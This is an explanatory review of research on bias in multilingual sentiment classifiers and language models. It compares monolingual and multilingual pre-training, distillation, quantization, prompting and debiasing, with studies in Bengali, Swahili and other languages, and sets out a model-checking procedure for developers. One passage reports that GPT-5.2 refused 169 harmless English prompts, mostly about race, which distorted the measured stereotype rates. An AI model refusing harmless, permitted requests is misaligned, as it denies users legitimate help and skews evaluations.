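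Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez trained their own BERT models from scratch. Each monolingual model had its own collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same number of articles in each collection. They trained one multilingual model on all five collections and another on a smaller mixture the size of a single collection, then fine-tuned every model on labels in one language. This is a fairer comparison than one between published models with different training texts, though the vocabularies still differed in size (30,522 entries against 121,806).

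Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez fine-tuned the public multilingual BERT on labels in either one language or all five. The Spanish classifier, for example, always learnt from Spanish labels, so this isn't zero-shot transfer. They tested whether adding labels in the other four languages changed its bias.

Levy and colleagues also measured bias differently. For each template, they computed the probability of positive sentiment for every group and took the standard deviation, which reflects how far apart the groups are. They then averaged this over the templates. Differences in opposite directions can't cancel out in this measure, but it doesn't show which group scores lower. The groups covered race, religion and nationality, and the majority was named like the others, so "white" appeared alongside "Black" and "Asian".

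The published scores allow 30 comparisons for each stage, covering three kinds of group in five languages, with separate sentences about women and men. Multilingual fine-tuning increased the spread in 26 of the 30, and the exceptions were race in English and Italian. For nationality in Hebrew, the spread in sentences about women rose from 0.078 to 0.202. Multilingual pre-training increased the spread in 14 comparisons, reduced it in 15 and left one unchanged. But its effect was fairly consistent within some languages. It increased the spread in all six Italian comparisons and reduced it in five of the six English ones.

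Some of the fine-tuning effect may come from the kind of text rather than the languages. Levy and colleagues used labelled Amazon reviews in English, Chinese and Spanish, but Facebook comments in Hebrew, and tweets and hotel reviews in Italian. When they used only the three languages with Amazon reviews, multilingual fine-tuning changed the predicted probabilities less. They also had only 6,618 labelled training examples per language, compared with 200,000 in Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez's study.

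Their results also show that a less accurate classifier is not always more biased. In Spanish, the monolingual model judged 94.6% of the sentences about race correctly, compared with 83.5% and 86.3% for the two multilingual models. Yet the spread between racial groups fell with multilingual pre-training, from 0.090 to 0.065 in sentences about women. A less accurate classifier can even look fairer by this measure, because if it is unsure about every sentence, its probabilities for all groups will be close together.

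The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Levy and colleagues left gender out of this comparison and did not test Japanese or German, where the other study found its most striking effects of pre-training. Their results don't bear on the grammar prediction either. The studies overlap only on race in English and Spanish. In Spanish, both found more bias from the labels. The spread between racial groups rose with multilingual fine-tuning, from 0.078 to 0.127 in sentences about women and from 0.062 to 0.069 in those about men. Even here the comparisons differed, because one study used immigrants' first names and the other used the names of racial groups. The matched models do rule out the general claim that multilingual pre-training makes sentiment classifiers more biased.

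A later experiment with larger models points further in that direction. In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained five monolingual models and one multilingual model that got a fifth of its text from each language. Each model had about 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 52 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The multilingual model showed less bias than the monolingual ones on two tests of stereotypes. One measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart, and the other measures whether it picks a stereotyped answer to a question. Nie and colleagues cite Levy's study as evidence that multilingual pre-training typically reduces bias, which overstates a result of 15 reductions and 14 increases. Their own experiment is better evidence, but it used no sentiment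 labels or fine-tuning, so it tests what a model learns in pre-training, not how a finished classifier scores a review.

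## How to choose and check a model for a language with few labels

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues end their paper by advising developers not to assume that more data will reduce bias, not to rely on averages alone, to watch for bias from other languages, to pay particular attention to racial bias, and to consider compressed models. These five recommendations are in no particular order and don't cover accuracy, but a developer can turn them into a procedure.

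### The procedure and its costs

1. List the options for the language. There may be a BERT model for that language alone, a multilingual model to fine-tune on whatever local labels exist, a zero-shot system, or a large language model that follows a written instruction. Training is fairly cheap. On four Nvidia V100 chips, each system with target-language labels took 6–8 hours, and the single zero-shot system took 15. Training each option five times shows how much its bias varies by chance.
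2. Measure accuracy in the language itself. A few hundred labelled reviews are enough for a rough figure. With 500 reviews, a measured accuracy of 45% has a margin of error of about four points, well below the gaps of 11 to 18 points that Amazon found between English and target-language labels. At half a minute per review, labelling them takes one person about four hours.
3. Run counterfactual pairs that mention groups who face prejudice locally. For *Bias Beyond English*, translating the templates took about four hours per language, after roughly a week in which the researchers and native speakers developed the process together. The Japanese translator was a professional and the others had training in linguistics. Finding out which groups to include takes extra time.
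4. Read the average and the contingency table together, and split both by group. This costs almost nothing, because the scores already exist.
5. Decide by the harm that matters in the application. A tutoring site should worry most about drops from 5 to 1. For a newspaper that charts the mood of thousands of comments, a small but consistent penalty for one group may be worse, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel out in the chart.

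A good result on a bias test does not prove that a system is safe. *Bias Beyond English* warns that such tests can give developers "a false sense of security", because they detect only the biases they are designed to measure. For example, the Spanish translator came from Spain, so the Spanish test may reveal little about how a classifier handles Mexican or Argentinian Spanish.

Machine-translating a bias test from another language can lose the bias it is meant to measure. In *Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (2026), Reaj, Das Gupta and colleagues machine-translated 100 gender-biased sentences from English and 100 from Chinese into Bengali. One of the researchers judged that only 24% of the English sentences and 33% of the Chinese ones were still biased and made sense in Bangladesh. (A table in the same paper gives 27% and 31%, for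 slightly larger samples.) Collecting examples from local people was also difficult. In rural and low-income areas, participants often confused gender bias with biological sex, and the researchers judged about 30% of the data they collected to be culturally misaligned.

Grammar can also make a test invalid. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviews 106 papers and collects examples. Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so "He was timid" and "She was timid" become the same sentence and can't be compared. Bengali pronouns are gender-neutral too, so a Bengali test needs names or words such as "brother" and "sister". The social groups to test also differ between countries. Researchers in India added caste, which English tests leave out, while some in Sweden and South Korea merged race with ethnicity and nationality.

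A test made for one language can be much larger than the 2023 tests. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (2024) audited Bengali sentiment tools with about 50,600 sentence pairs from an existing dataset. About half compare women with men, and the rest compare Hindus with Muslims or Bangladeshis with Indians. The sentences come from templates and from sources such as Wikipedia, classic literature and legal documents. They either name the group or imply it through kinship terms or everyday words that one community uses.

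### Are smaller models less biased?

The advice to consider compressed models is based on an experiment with distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues fine-tuned public distilled versions of BERT and multilingual BERT, which have half as many layers, on the same reviews as the full-size models.

In the monolingual systems, distillation tended to reduce gender bias. In the zero-shot systems, it reduced racial bias but clearly increased gender bias in German, Spanish and Chinese. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez write that distilled models were less biased "with a few exceptions", but for zero-shot systems the exceptions are three tests out of nine. They had no explanation for why distillation affected gender and racial bias differently.

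Using a smaller model lowered F1 by about one point on average. Scores did not drop in German or English, but the Chinese monolingual system fell from 0.56 to 0.53. The zero-shot system fell from 0.69 to 0.68 on American reviews. Nobody measured the change in the languages where people would use that system, and a smaller model could lose more in languages it handles less well.

The distillation also took place before fine-tuning, so the results are more useful to a developer who starts from a small pre-trained model than to one who compresses a finished classifier.

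Developers now often shrink large language models by quantization, which stores the parameters with less numerical precision. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) tested this on 13 bias benchmarks, all limited to Western contexts, and reports that it can increase or reduce bias in unexpected ways. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found trends in models such as LLaMA and Qwen but did not establish their causes, and left multilingual models to future work. Neither study gives a reason to expect that compression will reduce bias in, say, a Bengali classifier, so a compressed model needs its own bias test.

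### Languages that really lack data

Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish each have plenty of text, a dedicated BERT model and 200,000 labelled reviews. The zero-shot experiment simulates a shortage of labels by ignoring the existing ones, but it doesn't simulate a shortage of text. The monolingual systems, which usually came out best, depend on a model trained on a lot of text in one language. In a language with little text, that model would be worse, and the multilingual one might be the fairer choice. The study therefore provides the least evidence about languages with little text, where developers most need cross-lingual transfer.

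Some evidence comes from Bengali, which has more than 200 million speakers but relatively few resources for language technology. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tuned two pre-trained models on each of 19 Bengali sentiment datasets. One was multilingual BERT and the other was BanglaBERT, a model made for Bengali. The table shows how many of the 38 resulting classifiers gave one group significantly higher scores:

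| Comparison | Share of classifiers favouring each group |
|---|---|
| Gender | Men 61%, women 24% |
| Religion | Muslims 61%, Hindus 24% |
| Nationality | Bangladeshis 50%, Indians 26% |

The classifiers based on BanglaBERT were generally less biased. Both models were trained on the same labels, so the comparison resembles the one between the monolingual and intermediate systems in the 2023 study, and it supports the view that multilingual pre-training can increase bias. It is the closest to a replication in a language with fewer resources. But the two models differ in more than the number of languages in their pre-training data, and no classifier was trained on English labels, so the comparison doesn't test zero-shot transfer.

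Testing for gender alone isn't enough, because datasets in the audit that did well on one kind of identity often did badly on another. No dataset was free of bias, and the researchers found no significant link between a dataset's bias and the gender, religion or nationality of the people who made it.

Zhou and Lu (2025), in a different paper also called *Bias Beyond English*, tested six multilingual models in five languages, including Thai and Indonesian. They used 1,042 American test items, each with a stereotyped sentence and an altered version, and measured how much each model's probabilities for the two differed, with zero meaning equal treatment. Multilingual BERT, the model in the 2023 study, scored 46.8 in English, 58.9 in Indonesian and 90.7 in Thai.

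It is hard to tell how much of the Thai score reflects prejudice. Zhou and Lu translated the items with Google Translate, and the stereotypes are American. Their measure also ignores the direction of each difference, so random errors by a model that knows little Thai raise the score. But knowing little of a language can also lower the score. Qwen 2.5 scored 13.0 in Thai, which it doesn't officially support, and 26.4 in Chinese, which it handles well. Zhou and Lu attribute the low Thai score to the model not understanding the sentences. They did not test a Thai-only model, so we can't tell from their results whether one would be less biased.

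### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A developer in 2026 can skip fine-tuning and simply ask a large language model to score a review, perhaps with a few examples in the prompt. Yimam, Belay and colleagues, in *SAINT*, compared this with fine-tuning in two languages with many resources and two with fewer. They had about 1,500 to 1,900 texts per language, mostly from social media, each labelled as positive, negative or neutral. Around 1,000 of these were for training. The table shows the best F1 score for each approach, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

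| Language | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 90.8 | 79.8 |
| Hausa | 93.0 | 66.7 |
| German | 71.3 | 81.0 |
| English | 69.9 | 72.7 |

The best fine-tuned model in Amharic and Hausa was a multilingual model adapted to African languages and social media, similar to the intermediate system in the 2023 study. About a thousand labeled examples were enough for it to beat every prompted model by a wide margin.

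The lead may be smaller now, because the prompted models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are well behind the best models of late 2026. One annotator labelled all the texts in each language, so a fine-tuned model could learn that person's labelling habits, while a prompted model saw at most three examples. The Hausa test also seems to require little knowledge of Hausa, since a BERT model pre-trained on German reached 87.7 after fine-tuning. Yimam and colleagues measured only performance, so a developer would still have to test both kinds of model for bias.

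Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, for bias. They combined 50 unfinished sentences with descriptions of people, covering nine subjects such as race, religion and age, to make 4,900 English prompts. They then machine-translated the prompts into Swahili. They had the models complete each sentence and used a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check whether the completion contained a stereotype.

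Overall, the rate of stereotypes was almost the same in English and Swahili. GPT-5.2 produced them in 43.4% of English completions and 44.8% of Swahili ones, and Gemini in 37.9% and 38.0%. The largest change was in GPT-5.2's completions about race, where the rate rose 12 points, from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. This was GPT-5.2's only change that remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing nine subjects. Gemini's rate rose 8.3 points for race and 9 points for age, and Zhang and colleagues report that both changes were significant but had small effect sizes.

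GPT-5.2 also refused 169 prompts in English and none in Swahili, although the sentences were harmless. Of these refusals, 104 were for prompts about race, and they may explain most of the 12-point rise from English to Swahili. The reported statistics imply about 600 prompts about race in each language. If the judge counted refusals as free of stereotypes, excluding them raises the English rate from 39% to about 47%, much closer to the 51% in Swahili.

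Native speakers found systematic errors in the Swahili prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue that the translations stayed close to English and so, if anything, made Swahili and English look more alike. But translation errors can also change a model's answers, so they could have increased the differences between the languages.

The study compares one multilingual model in two languages, so it doesn't test the 2023 claim that cross-lingual transfer can worsen bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez compared a multilingual and a monolingual model in the same language. Their models also scored sentences, whereas GPT-5.2 completed them. To test the claim for Swahili, someone would need a similar model trained only on Swahili, to see whether it produced fewer stereotypes than GPT-5.2 does. Such a model would be hard to build because Swahili makes up about 0.01% of Common Crawl, a huge public collection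 of web pages, while English makes up more than 40%.

The counterfactual test works for prompted models with little change. A developer can prompt the model to score both sentences in each pair from 1 to 5, then enter the scores in the same contingency table. Refusals have no score, so the developer should count them separately. Instead of training the model several times, the developer can try several wordings of the instruction. They should also repeat the test whenever the provider updates the model.

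### Reducing the bias

There is less research on reducing bias than on testing for it. Of the 106 papers in the survey by Gamboa and colleagues, 74 tested no method of reducing bias. One likely reason, they write, is that many methods need special datasets that are easy to find only in English. Tests are also scarce in some widely spoken languages. The survey found fewer than five for Swahili and none for Hausa.

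Zhou and Lu tried to get around this by using English data to reduce bias in other languages. Their most successful method finds the direction in which a model's internal representations differ between groups and removes it. When they used only English text to find the direction, the method lowered the bias scores of XLM-RoBERTa, another multilingual model, by 22% in English, 23% in Indonesian and 34% in Thai. If this also works for finished sentiment classifiers, English data could help reduce their bias in other languages. Zhou and Lu did not test that, and they did not report how the change affected the model's performance on other tasks.

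For prompted models, the easiest way to try to reduce bias is to add an instruction to the prompt. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to approve or reject requests such as mortgage applications, in English and Dutch. The bias patterns were broadly similar in both languages, and often favoured women, younger people and African Americans. The most effective instruction narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by 27% on average. But Dutch has far more resources than Swahili or Hausa, and a model may follow such an instruction less reliably in a language it handles less well.

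In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues at Cohere argue that work on AI safety concentrates too much on English and on harms common in Western datasets. They recommend using both translated tests, which allow comparison between languages, and local tests, which capture harms specific to a place. People should correct the translations, because a harmful prompt can lose its meaning when translated badly. The paper also calls on AI companies to report which languages each model supports and how well it performs in each, which would make it much easier to list candidate models. Its main remedy is better multilingual models and data, but unlike the 2023 paper, it doesn't compare multilingual and monolingual models for bias.
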